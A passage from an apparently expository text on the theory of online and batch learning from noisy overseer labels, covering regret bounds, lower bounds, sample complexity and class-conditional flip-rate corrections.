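Suppose a learner ignores the noise and runs exponential weights on the recorded labels. Its observed losses lie between 0 and 1, so with η = √(ln K / T) its observed regret is at most 2√(T ln K). Dividing by 1 − 2ρ gives the bound in the table. Resler and Mansour include an extra factor of 1 − 2ρ in the step size in their printed statement of this result, but their proof uses √(ln K / T). With the extra factor, the bound at a flip rate of 40 per cent would again be 5,580.

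The comparison has to be with a fixed policy k, because a policy that isn't truly the best may match the recorded labels best by chance. An ordinary regret bound holds against every policy in the class, including the truly best one, which is what matters here.

The shortcut works for any algorithm with a regret guarantee on observed mistakes. For example, Orabona's *Online Learning* gives a sharper bound of √(2T ln K) for exponential weights, which lowers the three figures in the table to 303, 506 and 1,517. The shortcut also works for any other loss whose values on the two labels add up to a constant. It fails for most convex surrogate losses, because flipping the label does more than shrink and shift the average loss.

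We now have two learners with the same bound, one that corrects its losses and one that doesn't. They are in fact the same learner. The correction multiplies the weight of policy i by

exp(−ηℓ̃ₜ(i)) = exp(−ηcₜ(i)/(1 − 2ρ)) × exp(ηρ/(1 − 2ρ))

The second factor is the same for every policy, so it cancels when the learner converts weights into shares. This leaves the uncorrected update with a step size of η/(1 − 2ρ). If the corrected learner uses its tuned step size, η = (1 − 2ρ)√(ln K / T), then η/(1 − 2ρ) equals √(ln K / T), which is the uncorrected learner's step size. So both learners pick each policy with the same probability in every round. In every row of the table, the gap times the step size is 0.0215, so at any flip rate a policy that disagrees with the recorded label loses about 2.1 per cent of its weight relative to one that agrees.

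A learner can therefore get the full benefit of the correction without knowing ρ, or even that the labels are noisy. A wrong estimate of ρ is harmless if the learner uses it both to correct the losses and to set the step size, because the two errors cancel. If the learner uses the estimate only to correct the losses, the error has the same effect as a badly chosen step size. For instance, an estimate of 10 per cent when the true rate is 20 per cent makes the steps 25 per cent too small and raises the bound from 715 to about 745. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025), which applies the same kind of correction to the rewards used to train language models, likewise finds that errors in the estimated flip rates appear in its performance guarantee as a scaling factor.

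### When the overseer judges only the chosen answer

Under bandit feedback, the learner must estimate the losses of the policies it didn't pick. The standard method is to divide each observed loss by the probability of observing it. If the learner picks policy i, it estimates that policy's loss as cₜ(i)/qₜ(i) and every other policy's loss as zero. For a policy that the learner picks one time in 20, the estimate is 20 times the observed loss when the learner picks it and zero otherwise, which is right on average.

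The price is more scatter. The square of this estimate averages at most 1/qₜ(i), so the sum Σᵢ qₜ(i) × (average square) can be as large as K, compared with at most 1 when the learner sees every loss. The same proof on raw labels bounds the observed regret by (ln K)/η + ηKT. With η = √(ln K / (KT)) and a final division by 1 − 2ρ, the result is the bandit bound of Resler and Mansour:

R(T) ≤ 2√(TK ln K) / (1 − 2ρ)

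The flip rate raises the bound by the same factor as before. Because the learner lacks information about other answers, the bound also grows by a factor of √K. A learner with 100 policies therefore needs a million rounds to reach the average regret that the table gives for 10,000 rounds.

Here the corrected and uncorrected learners differ, because subtracting ρ changes only the chosen policy's estimate. The constant therefore cancels on average but not in each round. Raw labels also have the practical advantage that the estimates are never negative, so the exponent condition x ≤ 1 always holds. With correction at a flip rate of 40 per cent, an answer that agrees with the record has a loss of −2. If the learner had only a 1 per cent chance of picking that policy, the scaled estimate would be −200, and lower still for rarer policies. A single such estimate can greatly increase a policy's weight.

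### Gradient descent with corrected slopes

Exponential weights needs a separate weight for each policy, which is impossible when the policies are all the linear classifiers of some size. The learner can instead adjust a single classifier by gradient descent. For this case, Natarajan and colleagues prove a bound that allows class-conditional noise if the learner knows both flip rates.

The classifier has a weight vector θ and gives an input x the score ⟨θ, x⟩, the sum of each weight times the matching coordinate of x. Suppose inputs have length at most X, weight vectors must have length at most r, and the loss is convex with a slope of at most L. The weights start at zero. Each round has three steps.

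1. The learner scores the input xₜ with its current weights θₜ.
2. The overseer records a label. The learner works out the slope of the loss at that score for each of the two possible labels, and combines the slopes with the correction formula to get a corrected slope gₜ.
3. The learner moves its weights to θₜ − γgₜxₜ, where γ is the step size. If the result is longer than r, the learner shrinks it back to length r.

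Write vₜ for gₜxₜ, and let θ* be any fixed weight vector of length at most r. The proof follows the squared distance between θₜ and θ*. Shrinking the weights back into the allowed ball never moves them further from θ*, so

‖θₜ₊₁ − θ*‖² ≤ ‖θₜ − θ*‖² − 2γ⟨vₜ, θₜ − θ*⟩ + γ²‖vₜ‖²

When we add this up over all rounds, the intermediate distances cancel. The first distance is at most r and the last is at least zero, which leaves

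Σₜ ⟨vₜ, θₜ − θ*⟩ ≤ r²/(2γ) + (γ/2) Σₜ ‖vₜ‖²

As with exponential weights, this is true for every sequence of flips. The current weights θₜ depend only on earlier labels, so averaging vₜ over the current flip gives the slope of the true loss at θₜ. Because the true loss is convex, that slope times θₜ − θ* is at least the true loss of θₜ minus the true loss of θ*. The left side therefore averages to at least the regret against θ*. On the right, the corrected slope is never larger than L̃ = (1 + |ρ+ − ρ−|)L/J, so the length of vₜ is at most L̃X. Setting γ = r/(L̃X√T) gives

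R(T) ≤ L̃ r X √T

Relative to clean labels, the bound and the largest slope rise by the same factor. That factor is 1.67 when both flip rates are 20 per cent and 2 when they are 30 and 10 per cent. If r, X and L are all 1, the bound after 10,000 rounds is 100 with clean labels, 167 with the equal flip rates and 200 with the unequal ones.

With rates of 30 and 10 per cent, the corrected slope can reach 2L after a recorded yes but only 1.33L after a recorded no. The theorem uses the larger figure throughout, although the proof needs only the average square of the slope. If half the correct labels are yes, then 40 per cent of the recorded labels are yes, and a step size tuned to the average square gives a factor of 1.63. If all the correct labels are yes, the factor is 1.83. Unequal rates therefore sometimes give a larger factor than equal rates with the same J.

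The logistic loss has a smaller factor than the general formula gives, because the sizes of its slopes for the two labels add up to 1 and so can't both be large at the same score. The factor falls to 1.33 when both flip rates are 20 per cent, and to 1.5 when they are 30 and 10 per cent.

This theorem bounds the surrogate loss directly and the number of mistakes only indirectly. For example, the hinge loss is never smaller than the mistake count, so the learner's expected mistakes are at most the best classifier's total hinge loss plus the regret bound. If the best classifier has a large hinge loss, this guarantee is weak even when the regret is small.

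### Numerical scores with errors that average zero

If an overseer's numerical scores have errors that average zero, the observed losses need no correction. The inequality that Resler and Mansour prove for exponential weights accepts any estimate for which −η times the estimate never exceeds 1, so it covers errors of limited size. If the error's variance is at most σ², the average square of the observed loss is at most 1 + σ², and tuning the step size gives

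R(T) ≤ 2√((1 + σ²) T ln K)

This bound requires T to be at least b² ln K, where b is the largest possible error. With 100 policies, 10,000 rounds and true losses between 0 and 1, errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 raise the bound from 429 to 480. A standard deviation of 2, twice the range of the true losses, raises it to 960.

The formula also covers corrected flips, whose variance is 0.44 at a flip rate of 20 per cent and 6 at 40 per cent. It gives bounds of 516 and 1,136, which are lower than the 715 and 2,146 in the table because the earlier proof rounded the average square up to 1/(1 − 2ρ)². As ρ approaches one half, the bound from the exact variance is still proportional to 1/(1 − 2ρ), but with half the constant.

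Unbounded errors, such as Gaussian ones, will occasionally break the condition on the exponent. Gradient descent has no such condition, so it can tolerate Gaussian errors in the slopes.

### Why each flip must be fresh

Both proofs depend on the flips at the same point, where the learner's current probabilities or weights "depend only on earlier labels". For exponential weights, this gives

average of qₜ(i) ℓ̃ₜ(i), given everything before round t = qₜ(i) ℓₜ(i)

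The left side is the average of a product, which generally differs from the product of the averages. The two are equal here because the flip in round t does not depend on qₜ(i). The full condition is that, given the correct label, the current flip must be independent of everything that happened before the round and of the action the learner takes in it.

The condition concerns only the current flip, so a learner trained on noisy labels can satisfy it even though past flips have shaped everything it does. Orabona's *Online Learning* uses the example of a gambler who bets at even odds on a fair coin. The gambler may use every earlier toss to choose the size and side of each bet, but the expected gain on the next toss is still zero. Mathematicians call the running total of such gains a martingale. Here, the learner's probabilities correspond to the bets and the overseer's errors to the tosses.

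Suppose the first three labels are flipped and push the learner towards a bad policy. The learner will make more mistakes for a while, and the regret bound counts those mistakes through its term for scatter. But the fourth label is wrong with probability ρ whichever policy the learner favours, so the fourth set of corrected losses is right on average, and later labels tend to move the learner back towards better policies. The proofs would fail if favouring a bad policy made the next label more likely to be wrong in the same direction.

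The inputs may also depend on past flips. *Robust Online Classification* lets the adversary choose each input after seeing all the labels recorded so far, but the adversary must not know the current flip in advance. Suppose it learns when the overseer is about to err, which happens in a random 20 per cent of rounds. In those rounds it sends a red-flagged item whose correct label is no, and in all others it sends an unflagged item whose correct label is yes. The flips are independent of the past and have the right overall rate, but the recorded label is always yes. A policy that predicts no for flagged items and yes for the rest is always correct, yet it disagrees with the recorded label in a fifth of the rounds, while a policy that always predicts yes matches every recorded label. The learner cannot discover the better policy, so its regret grows by 20 in every hundred rounds. The condition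 includes the words "given the correct label" to rule out this case.

It matters most that the overseer's error rate not depend on the learner's action when the overseer judges free-form replies. Suppose one policy writes plain replies, 70 per cent of which are good, and another writes confident replies, 60 per cent of which are good. The overseer wrongly rejects 20 per cent of good replies in both styles, but it wrongly approves 20 per cent of the bad plain replies and 50 per cent of the bad confident ones. It therefore approves 62 per cent of the plain replies and 68 per cent of the confident ones. A learner that follows these judgments settles on the confident policy and adds ten points of regret per hundred rounds indefinitely. This happens even if the errors are independent from round to round, because their rate depends on which policy the learner chooses.

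Frozen noise breaks the condition too, from the second time the learner trains on a label.

### What can go wrong in a single run

The bounds so far are on expected regret, which averages over all possible sequences of flips, but a deployed system goes through only one. An expected regret of 715 over 10,000 rounds could mean a regret of 10,000 in one run out of 20 and about 226 in each of the others. A high-probability bound rules this out by limiting the regret in all but a small fraction δ of runs.

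For exponential weights with full information, such a bound takes only one further step. The observed regret on raw labels is at most 2√(T ln K) for every sequence of flips, so only the gap between observed and true regret is left to control. In each round, the observed difference between the learner's loss and policy k's averages 1 − 2ρ times the true difference, whatever happened earlier. It strays from that average by at most 2(1 − ρ). The deviations are therefore like the gambler's gains. The Hoeffding–Azuma inequality states that if T such gains are each at most B in size, their total exceeds B√(2T ln(1/δ)) with probability at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ,

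R(T) ≤ [2√(T ln K) + 2(1 − ρ)√(2T ln(1/δ))] / (1 − 2ρ)

With 100 policies, 10,000 rounds and a flip rate of 20 per cent, regret stays below about 1,525 in 99 per cent of runs. After a million rounds, the limit is about 15,250, or 1.5 mistakes per hundred rounds. Both terms in the bound grow like √T and contain 1/(1 − 2ρ), so requiring near certainty does not change how regret depends on the flip rate. This bound averages over the learner's random choice of policy in each round. Counting those choices adds a term of order √(T ln(1/δ)) that doesn't depend on ρ.

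The formula assumes that the correct labels are fixed in advance, so the best policy is fixed too. If an adversary chooses labels in response to earlier flips, the best policy depends partly on chance. The bound must then hold for all K policies at once, so ln(K/δ) replaces ln(1/δ). For 100 policies and δ = 1 per cent, this makes the second term about 1.4 times as large.

Bandit feedback requires a change to the algorithm. *Explore no more* (Neu, 2015) explains that the estimates cₜ(i)/qₜ(i) fluctuate too much for the usual algorithm to have a high-probability guarantee, because qₜ(i) can be tiny. Earlier methods limited the fluctuations by making the learner choose at random among all actions in roughly √(KT) rounds, which is wasteful when most actions are bad. Neu instead adds a small constant to the denominator. This makes the estimates slightly too low on average but limits their size,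 so the learner no longer has to try bad actions on purpose.

For 100 actions and a million rounds, this method limits regret on clean labels to about 96,000 in 99 per cent of runs. The same division by 1 − 2ρ, together with the Hoeffding–Azuma term for the flips, extends the guarantee to noisy labels. At a flip rate of 20 per cent, regret stays below about 167,000 in at least 98 per cent of runs. The term for the flips contributes only about 8,000 of the increase, and the division accounts for the rest.

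## Can any algorithm do better, and when is the cost more than this factor?

Resler and Mansour prove that no algorithm can avoid the factor 1/(1 − 2ρ) on every problem. Their proof uses a problem in which one action is so slightly better than the rest that no learner can detect it through the flips. On easier problems, where the best policy is clearly better than the others, the flips multiply the regret by about 1/(1 − 2ρ)², although the regret itself is much smaller.

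### One slightly better action

The adversary secretly picks one of the K actions at random. In each round, that action has a true loss of 1 with probability 1/2 − δ, and every other action has a true loss of 1 with probability 1/2. The flips shrink the visible gap from δ to (1 − 2ρ)δ. Resler and Mansour choose the gap

δ = √(ln K / T) / (6(1 − 2ρ))

or 1/2 if that is smaller. Their proof has four steps.

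1. After T rounds, the best action's observed losses add up to T/2 − √(T ln K)/6 on average. The total is at least about that high half the time.
2. The observed total of any other action is the number of heads in T fair coin tosses. If there are enough actions, the luckiest of these totals falls below the level in step 1 at least half the time.
3. So with probability at least 1/4, some other action looks better than the best one. By Bayes' rule, the action with the lowest observed total is the best possible guess, so every learner guesses wrong at least a quarter of the time. Earlier in the run it has less evidence and can do no better.
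4. Each round spent on a wrong action costs δ on average, so the expected regret is at least Tδ/4.

Substituting the value of δ gives

R(T) ≥ √(T ln K) / (24(1 − 2ρ))

or T/8 when δ reaches its ceiling of 1/2. With 66 million actions, 10,000 rounds and a flip rate of 40 per cent, for example, the best action's true advantage is 3.5 percentage points and its visible advantage is 0.7. Its observed total averages 4,929, but the luckiest of the others typically has about 4,720.

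The theorem requires a flip rate above 25 per cent and at least e¹⁸ (about 66 million) actions, but neither condition matters much. At lower flip rates the factor 1/(1 − 2ρ) is at most 2, and noisy labels can't make the problem easier than clean ones, because a learner with clean labels could flip some of them itself. With fewer actions, a similar argument using two actions gives a lower bound of order √T/(1 − 2ρ), which lacks only the factor √(ln K), at most about 4.2.

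The upper bound 2√(T ln K)/(1 − 2ρ) is 48 times the lower bound, so the theorem shows how regret grows with the flip rate but not exactly how large the regret is.

For bandit feedback, Resler and Mansour prove a lower bound on regret of order √(TK)/(1 − 2ρ), again capped at T, for every flip rate ρ. Their upper bound is larger by a factor of √(ln K), but noise doesn't cause this gap. They cite algorithms that achieve order √(TK) on clean labels, and running one of these on the recorded labels multiplies the bound by only 1/(1 − 2ρ).

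### The price in labels

Average regret falls in proportion to 1/√T, so a learner with noisy labels needs 1/(1 − 2ρ)² times as many rounds to reach the same average regret bound as one with clean labels. The last two columns of the table below apply the bound 2√(T ln K)/(1 − 2ρ) to 100 policies.

| Flip rate | Regret multiplier | Label multiplier | Labels for a bound of 5 mistakes per 100 rounds | Rounds for which the bound is vacuous |
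|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 7,400 | 18 |
| 10% | 1.25 | 1.56 | 11,500 | 28 |
| 20% | 1.67 | 2.78 | 20,500 | 51 |
| 30% | 2.5 | 6.25 | 46,100 | 115 |
| 40% | 5 | 25 | 184,000 | 460 |
| 45% | 10 | 100 | 737,000 | 1,842 |

The factor doesn't grow with T, but it can be large. Replacing an overseer who errs 10 per cent of the time with one who errs 30 per cent doubles the regret bound and quadruples the number of labels needed. If labels are the main expense, each judgment from the more careful overseer is therefore worth up to four times as much.

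Regret can't exceed T, so the bound is vacuous until T passes 4 ln K/(1 − 2ρ)². For 100 policies and 10,000 rounds, it is vacuous at flip rates ρ above 47.9 per cent. A better proof could change this threshold but not eliminate it, because the lower bound is T/8 when 1 − 2ρ is below √(ln K/T)/3. Every learner then has regret proportional to T on the hardest problems.

### A fixed gap squares the factor

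The adversary in the lower bound adjusts the gap δ to the flip rate and the number of rounds. To see why this matters, suppose the best policy beats each of the others by δ per round. Its visible lead after n rounds is (1 − 2ρ)δn, while the luck of the other policies is of order √(n ln K). The lead therefore stands out after about ln K/((1 − 2ρ)²δ²) rounds. Until then, each round costs up to δ, so the total cost is of order

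ln K / ((1 − 2ρ)²δ)

or δT if the run ends first. For a given T, the worst gap makes these two quantities equal, which gives δ = √(ln K/T)/(1 − 2ρ) and a regret of order √(T ln K)/(1 − 2ρ). The worst gap is wider when there is more noise, and this cancels one of the two factors of 1/(1 − 2ρ). If the gap is fixed and the run is long, nothing cancels and the factor stays squared.

With two policies, we can calculate exactly how much regret the flips add. Suppose the policies always disagree and one of them is always right. The learner follows whichever policy has matched more recorded labels so far, and tosses a coin when they are tied. The right policy's lead is the number of recorded labels that matched it minus the number that matched the wrong policy. The lead starts at zero, and with each new label it rises by one with probability 1 − ρ or falls by one with probability ρ.

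1. Because the lead drifts upward, it is certain to climb back after a fall. The probability that it ever drops one level below its current value is ρ/(1 − ρ).
2. From any level, the lead can return by falling first, with probability ρ, or by rising first and then dropping, with probability (1 − ρ) × ρ/(1 − ρ) = ρ. The chance of a return is therefore 2ρ, and the lead spends 1/(1 − 2ρ) rounds on average at each level it reaches.
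3. It reaches level −k with probability (ρ/(1 − ρ))ᵏ. Adding up all the negative levels gives an average of ρ/(1 − 2ρ)² rounds below zero.
4. The learner errs in every round in which the lead is negative and in half of those in which it is zero. The expected number of mistakes, over an unlimited number of rounds, is

ρ/(1 − 2ρ)² + 1/(2(1 − 2ρ)) = 1/(2(1 − 2ρ)²)

With clean labels, the learner makes half a mistake on average, because it has to guess in the first round. Flipping each label with probability ρ multiplies this by exactly 1/(1 − 2ρ)². No learner can do better on average over the two possible correct policies, because the policy that has matched more labels is always more likely to be right.

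This also holds when neither policy is perfect. Suppose one policy errs on a random 5 per cent of inputs and the other on a different 15 per cent. They disagree in a fifth of the rounds, and the better policy is right in three-quarters of those. Clean labels therefore match its answer in 75 per cent of disagreements, and labels with a 20 per cent flip rate match it in 65 per cent. The same calculation gives a total regret of 1 with clean labels and 2.78 with noisy ones, a ratio of exactly 1/0.6². The squared factor therefore applies to one fixed problem as T grows, and the single factor to the worst problem for a given T.

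### One perfect policy among many

Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz, in *Agnostic Online Learning* (2009), extend this to K policies, one of which is always right. If no label has a flip rate above ρ, their learner's expected number of true mistakes, over any number of rounds, is at most

ln K / (1 − 2√(ρ(1 − ρ)))

The denominator equals (1 − 2ρ)² divided by 1 + 2√(ρ(1 − ρ)). That divisor is between 1 and 2, so the bound lies between ln K/(1 − 2ρ)² and twice that.

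The learner uses exponential weights with a different step size. To see how the bound arises, let w be the perfect policy's share of the total weight and follow ln(1/w), which starts at ln K and never falls below zero. In each round, let v be the share held by policies that answer wrongly, which is also the learner's probability of making a mistake. A correct label multiplies 1/w by 1 − v + ve^(−η), and a flipped one multiplies it by 1 − v + ve^η. Since ln(1 + x) ≤ x, the average change in ln(1/w) is at most

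v × [(1 − ρ)e^(−η) + ρe^η − 1]

The bracket has its minimum value, −(1 − 2√(ρ(1 − ρ))), when e^η = √((1 − ρ)/ρ). Since ln(1/w) can fall by at most ln K in total, the expected number of mistakes, which is the sum of v over all rounds, can't exceed the bound.

| Flip rate | Two policies that always disagree, exact | 100 policies, upper bound | 100 policies, √T bound after 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
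| 0% | 0.5 | 4.6 | 429 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 11.5 | 536 |
| 20% | 1.4 | 23 | 715 |
| 30% | 3.1 | 55 | 1,073 |
| 40% | 12.5 | 228 | 2,146 |
| 45% | 50 | 919 | 4,292 |

A perfect policy makes the problem more sensitive to noise, but the learner still makes fewer mistakes than without one at every flip rate in the table. It can also make far fewer mistakes than the overseer. At a flip rate of 25 per cent, the overseer mislabels about 2,500 items in 10,000 rounds, while a learner with 100 policies makes at most 34 mistakes however long it runs.

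To get this bound, the learner has to know the flip rate or an upper limit on it. At a flip rate of 20 per cent, the best step size halves a policy's weight each time it disagrees with the recorded label. The step size behind the √T bound removes about 2 per cent of the weight, which protects the learner in problems where the best policy is barely ahead. But if the other 99 policies are always wrong, the learner makes about 360 mistakes in 10,000 rounds with this smaller step size, compared with at most 23 with the larger one.

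*Robust Online Classification*, later presented as *Information-theoretic Limits of Online Classification with Noisy Labels*, proves that the squared factor is unavoidable, which Ben-David and colleagues had not done. The proof uses log₂K separate yes-or-no questions and one policy for every possible set of answers. The adversary repeats each question for a long stretch before asking the next. The answer to one question doesn't help with the others, so each stretch is a new two-policy problem. By the exact calculation above, every learner then makes at least log₂K/(2(1 − 2ρ)²) mistakes in a long enough run, averaged over the possible sets of answers. With 128 policies and a flip rate of 40 per cent, this lower bound is 88 mistakes, and the upper bound is 240. The two bounds differ by at most a factor of 2.8 at every flip rate.

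The same paper covers overseers who can record more than yes or no. It replaces the flip rate with the squared Hellinger distance between the distributions of the overseer's records under the two possible correct labels. This distance is the sum, over all possible records, of the squared difference between the square roots of the record's probabilities under the two labels. For simple flips at rate ρ, it equals 2(1 − 2√(ρ(1 − ρ))), twice the denominator in Ben-David and colleagues' bound. When each correct label has one fixed distribution of records, the number of mistakes on the hardest problems is of order ln K divided by this distance.

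The example of an overseer who may answer "unsure" shows why the distance is useful. Suppose the overseer records the correct label 50 per cent of the time, the wrong one 10 per cent of the time and "unsure" otherwise. If forced to choose, they would toss a coin when unsure and err 30 per cent of the time. Allowing "unsure" raises the squared distance from 0.17 to 0.31 and, in the two-policy problem, lowers the expected number of mistakes from 3.1 to 1.9, because the learner can ignore the cases where the overseer would have tossed a coin.

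### When the cost is not a constant factor at all

With clean labels, the number of mistakes can be much smaller than ln K. Suppose exactly one of a million possible inputs deserves a yes, and there is one policy for each input it could be. A learner that answers no until it sees a yes makes at most one mistake. The Littlestone dimension measures this kind of difficulty in general. It is the smallest limit on mistakes that a deterministic learner can guarantee on clean labels when some policy is perfect. In this example it is 1, while ln K is 13.8.

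Noise removes this advantage. Suppose the adversary goes through all million inputs repeatedly and the flip rate is 20 per cent. After one pass, 200,000 ordinary inputs have been recorded as yes, and after five passes about 320 have been recorded as yes every time. Such inputs become rare after about eight passes, and the learner is likely to err at least once in many of those passes. Ben-David and colleagues show that the number of mistakes on this problem is of order ln K. If there are infinitely many possible inputs, it is of order ln T, so the ratio of the noisy total to the clean total grows without limit as the run gets longer. Their general upper bound for infinite classes is the Littlestone dimension times ln T, divided by 1 − 2√(ρ(1 − ρ)).

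### The same square in batch learning

A batch learner receives all its labels at once, on inputs drawn from a fixed distribution, and has to return one policy. The squared factor appears here as a multiplier on the amount of data. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, gives a proof of Angluin and Laird's basic result. If one of K policies is perfect, the policy that disagrees least with the recorded labels has a true error rate below ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, once the number of labels reaches

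2 ln(2K/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2ρ)²)

Here δ is the allowed probability of failure. The visible gap in disagreement rate between the perfect policy and one with error ε is (1 − 2ρ)ε. The learner has to measure every policy's disagreement rate to within half that gap, and the number of labels needed grows with the inverse square of this margin. For 100 policies, a target error of 5 per cent and 99 per cent confidence, the formula gives 7,900 labels if none are flipped, 22,000 at a flip rate of 20 per cent and 198,000 at 40 per cent.

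Diochnos credits Laird with a bound that grows like 1/ε instead of 1/ε², but the squared noise factor remains. The simple proof estimates each policy's error separately, so it requires extra labels to average out random scatter on inputs where the policies agree. Only the inputs where they disagree help tell them apart, and a policy with error ε disagrees with the perfect one on a fraction ε of inputs. The learner needs about ln K/(1 − 2ρ)² labels from that fraction, or ln K/(ε(1 − 2ρ)²) in all. Diochnos cites Simon, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, and Aslam and Decatur for results on infinite classes and a fuller account of what is necessary.

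The online bound gives the same scaling. If a learner processes T random inputs and returns the policy it used in a randomly chosen round, that policy's expected error is the learner's expected number of mistakes divided by T. For 100 policies and a 20 per cent flip rate, 461 labels are enough for an expected error of 5 per cent. This guarantee holds on average over runs, so it is weaker than the 99 per cent confidence above.

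Gentile and Helmbold (1998), in *Improved Lower Bounds for Learning from Noisy Examples*, derive lower bounds on the number of labels by dividing the information needed to identify a good enough policy by the most that one noisy label can provide. A clean yes-or-no label carries at most one bit. A standard formula puts the maximum at 0.28 bits when the flip rate ρ is 20 per cent and 0.03 bits when it is 40 per cent. When ρ is near one half, the maximum is about 0.72 × (1 − 2ρ)². Picking out one policy from 1,024 takes 10 bits, so it requires at least 10 clean labels, about 36 labels at a 20 per cent flip rate, or about 340 at 40 per cent.

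Gentile and Helmbold also find a batch counterpart to the ln T effect. For some natural infinite classes, including linear classifiers, reaching a target error ε at a fixed flip rate takes more labels than with clean labels, by a factor that grows like log(1/ε) as ε falls.

All these limits concern data and ignore computing time. Picking the policy with the fewest disagreements is easy for 100 policies, but Angluin and Laird proved it NP-hard even for rules that answer yes when every feature on a chosen list is present. An efficient algorithm may therefore need more labels than the statistical minimum. Diakonikolas, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2023) studied linear classifiers under random flips when every input lies at least a fixed distance from the boundary. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the statistical minimum grows like 1/ε, while the number of labels their efficient algorithm needs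 grows like 1/ε². They also prove lower bounds for broad families of efficient algorithms, which suggest that no efficient algorithm can fully close this gap.

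## What if the flip rates are unequal, unknown or different for each item?

When every label has the same chance ρ of being flipped, the noise multiplies the regret of a learner that ignores it by only 1/(1 − 2ρ). If the overseer makes one kind of error more often than the other, the same learner can settle on a bad policy and never leave it.

### Unequal rates move the threshold

Suppose a learner approves or rejects software patches on the basis of short summaries, and a share η of the patches with a given summary deserve a yes. The learner should approve them if η is above 1/2. The recorded share of yes, ρ− + Jη, is above 1/2 only when

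η > (1/2 − ρ−)/J

Natarajan and colleagues prove that the best policy for the recorded labels uses this threshold in place of 1/2. The two thresholds are equal under symmetric noise. With ρ+ = 0.4 and ρ− = 0, the threshold is 0.5/0.6, or 83 per cent. If 70 per cent of the patches deserve a yes, the overseer records yes for only 42 per cent, and a learner that copies the majority rejects every patch. It is then wrong 70 per cent of the time instead of 30 per cent, so its regret grows by 0.4 a round. More data doesn't help, because most of the recorded labels are no.

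Rejecting items with share η adds 2η − 1 to the regret each round. This amount is greatest just below the threshold, where it equals (ρ+ − ρ−)/J.

| ρ+ | ρ− | J | Threshold | Greatest cost per 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 0.6 | 50% | 0 |
| 30% | 10% | 0.6 | 67% | 33 |
| 40% | 0% | 0.6 | 83% | 67 |
| 10% | 30% | 0.6 | 33% | 33 |
| 60% | 10% | 0.3 | none | 100 |

This problem doesn't affect items whose correct label is always the same, provided both rates are below one half. The overseer records yes with probability 1 − ρ+, which is more than half, if every patch with a given summary deserves a yes, and with probability ρ−, which is less than half, if none does. The majority of recorded labels is therefore right in both cases. In the last row of the table, ρ+ is above one half, so the learner rejects even items that always deserve a yes, although J is still positive.

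This works only if the policy class can treat each kind of item separately. Otherwise, unequal rates can do lasting harm even if every item's true label is certain. Compared with the correct decision, a wrong rejection adds 1 − 2ρ+ to the expected number of errors measured against the recorded labels, and a wrong approval adds 1 − 2ρ−. If ρ+ is 40 per cent and ρ− is zero, these are 0.2 and 1. A policy that wrongly rejects ten items in every hundred then looks better than one that wrongly approves three, and choosing it adds seven mistakes per hundred rounds.

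### Charging different costs for the two labels

The learner can undo the shift by weighting the two kinds of disagreement differently. In the method of label-dependent costs, which Natarajan and colleagues analyse, rejecting an item recorded as yes costs 1 − α and approving an item recorded as no costs α, where

α = (1 − ρ+ + ρ−)/2

If the correct label is yes, rejecting costs (1 − α)(1 − ρ+) on average and approving costs αρ+. The difference is 1 − α − ρ+, which equals J/2. If the correct label is no, approving costs α(1 − ρ−) on average and rejecting costs (1 − α)ρ−. The difference is α − ρ−, which also equals J/2. So the wrong answer costs J/2 more than the right one whichever label is correct, and regret measured in these costs is J/2 times the true regret. For the patches above, α is 0.3. Rejecting them costs 0.7 × 0.42 = 0.29 a round and approving them costs 0.3 × 0.58 = 0.17, so the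 learner now approves.

Natarajan and colleagues state the result for data from a fixed distribution, but the calculation holds round by round, so it also works online. No cost exceeds (1 + |ρ+ − ρ−|)/2, so exponential weights run on these costs has

R(T) ≤ 2(1 + |ρ+ − ρ−|)√(T ln K) / J

For rates of 40 per cent and zero, the multiplier is 2.33. The corrected loss has the same multiplier because, when the loss counts mistakes, the two methods differ only by a change of scale and a shift common to all policies.

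The weight α depends only on the difference between the two rates. If an overseer rejects good answers 20 percentage points more often than they approve bad ones, α should be 0.4, whether the rates are 20 and 0 per cent or 35 and 15 per cent. The overall level of noise affects only the best step size.

The method also works with surrogate losses and keeps them convex. This includes the hinge loss, which the unbiased correction makes non-convex. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that two existing methods, weighted logistic regression and support vector machines with a different error weight for each label, tolerate class-conditional noise. Their guarantee contains a term for how far the policy class falls short of the best possible rule, so it ensures the best possible accuracy only for rich classes.

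In their tests with flip rates of 30 and 10 per cent, the weighted support vector machine reached 92 per cent accuracy on the thyroid dataset and 89 per cent on the image dataset, compared with 80 and 83 per cent for the corrected logistic loss. On the other four datasets, it was about as accurate as predicting the same label for every item. On one of these, the heart dataset, it reached 57 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for the corrected loss. The weighted machine also did poorly on these four datasets when the flip rates were equal, so the weighting is probably not the cause.

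### What a wrong estimate costs

Both remedies need information about the flip rates, and a developer will usually have only estimates. Suppose the true ρ+ is higher than its estimate by Δ, and the estimate of ρ− is right. Let Ĵ be the signal factor computed from the estimates. The learner has built its corrected loss ℓ̃ so that, for a correct label of yes,

(1 − ρ+ + Δ) ℓ̃(s, +) + (ρ+ − Δ) ℓ̃(s, −) = ℓ(s, +)

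The overseer really records no with probability ρ+, so the average corrected loss is higher than this by Δ times the gap ℓ̃(s, −) − ℓ̃(s, +). That gap is 1/Ĵ times the gap between the original losses, which gives an average of

(1 − Δ/Ĵ) ℓ(s, +) + (Δ/Ĵ) ℓ(s, −)

If the learner underestimates the rate at which the overseer flips correct yeses by Δ, its corrected loss is, on average, the loss it would get without correction if the overseer flipped correct yeses with probability Δ/Ĵ, where Ĵ is one minus the sum of the assumed flip rates. Suppose the overseer flips 30 per cent of correct yeses and 10 per cent of correct noes, but the learner assumes 20 and 10. Then Ĵ = 0.7 and the remaining flip rate is 14 per cent. The learner approves an item only if the probability that yes is correct exceeds 58 per cent, compared with 67 per cent without the correction and 50 per cent with no flips. If the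 learner instead overestimates the rate, Δ is negative and it approves too many items.

A residual flip in one class biases the learner in every round, which adds a term proportional to T to the regret. When regret counts mistakes, this term is at most |Δ|T/J, a limit reached when items fall just below the learner's threshold. With true rates of 30 and 10 per cent, an error of ten points can add up to 17 mistakes per hundred rounds, and an error of one point up to 1.7. With 100 policies, the added regret from a one-point error can exceed the √T bound after about 265,000 rounds.

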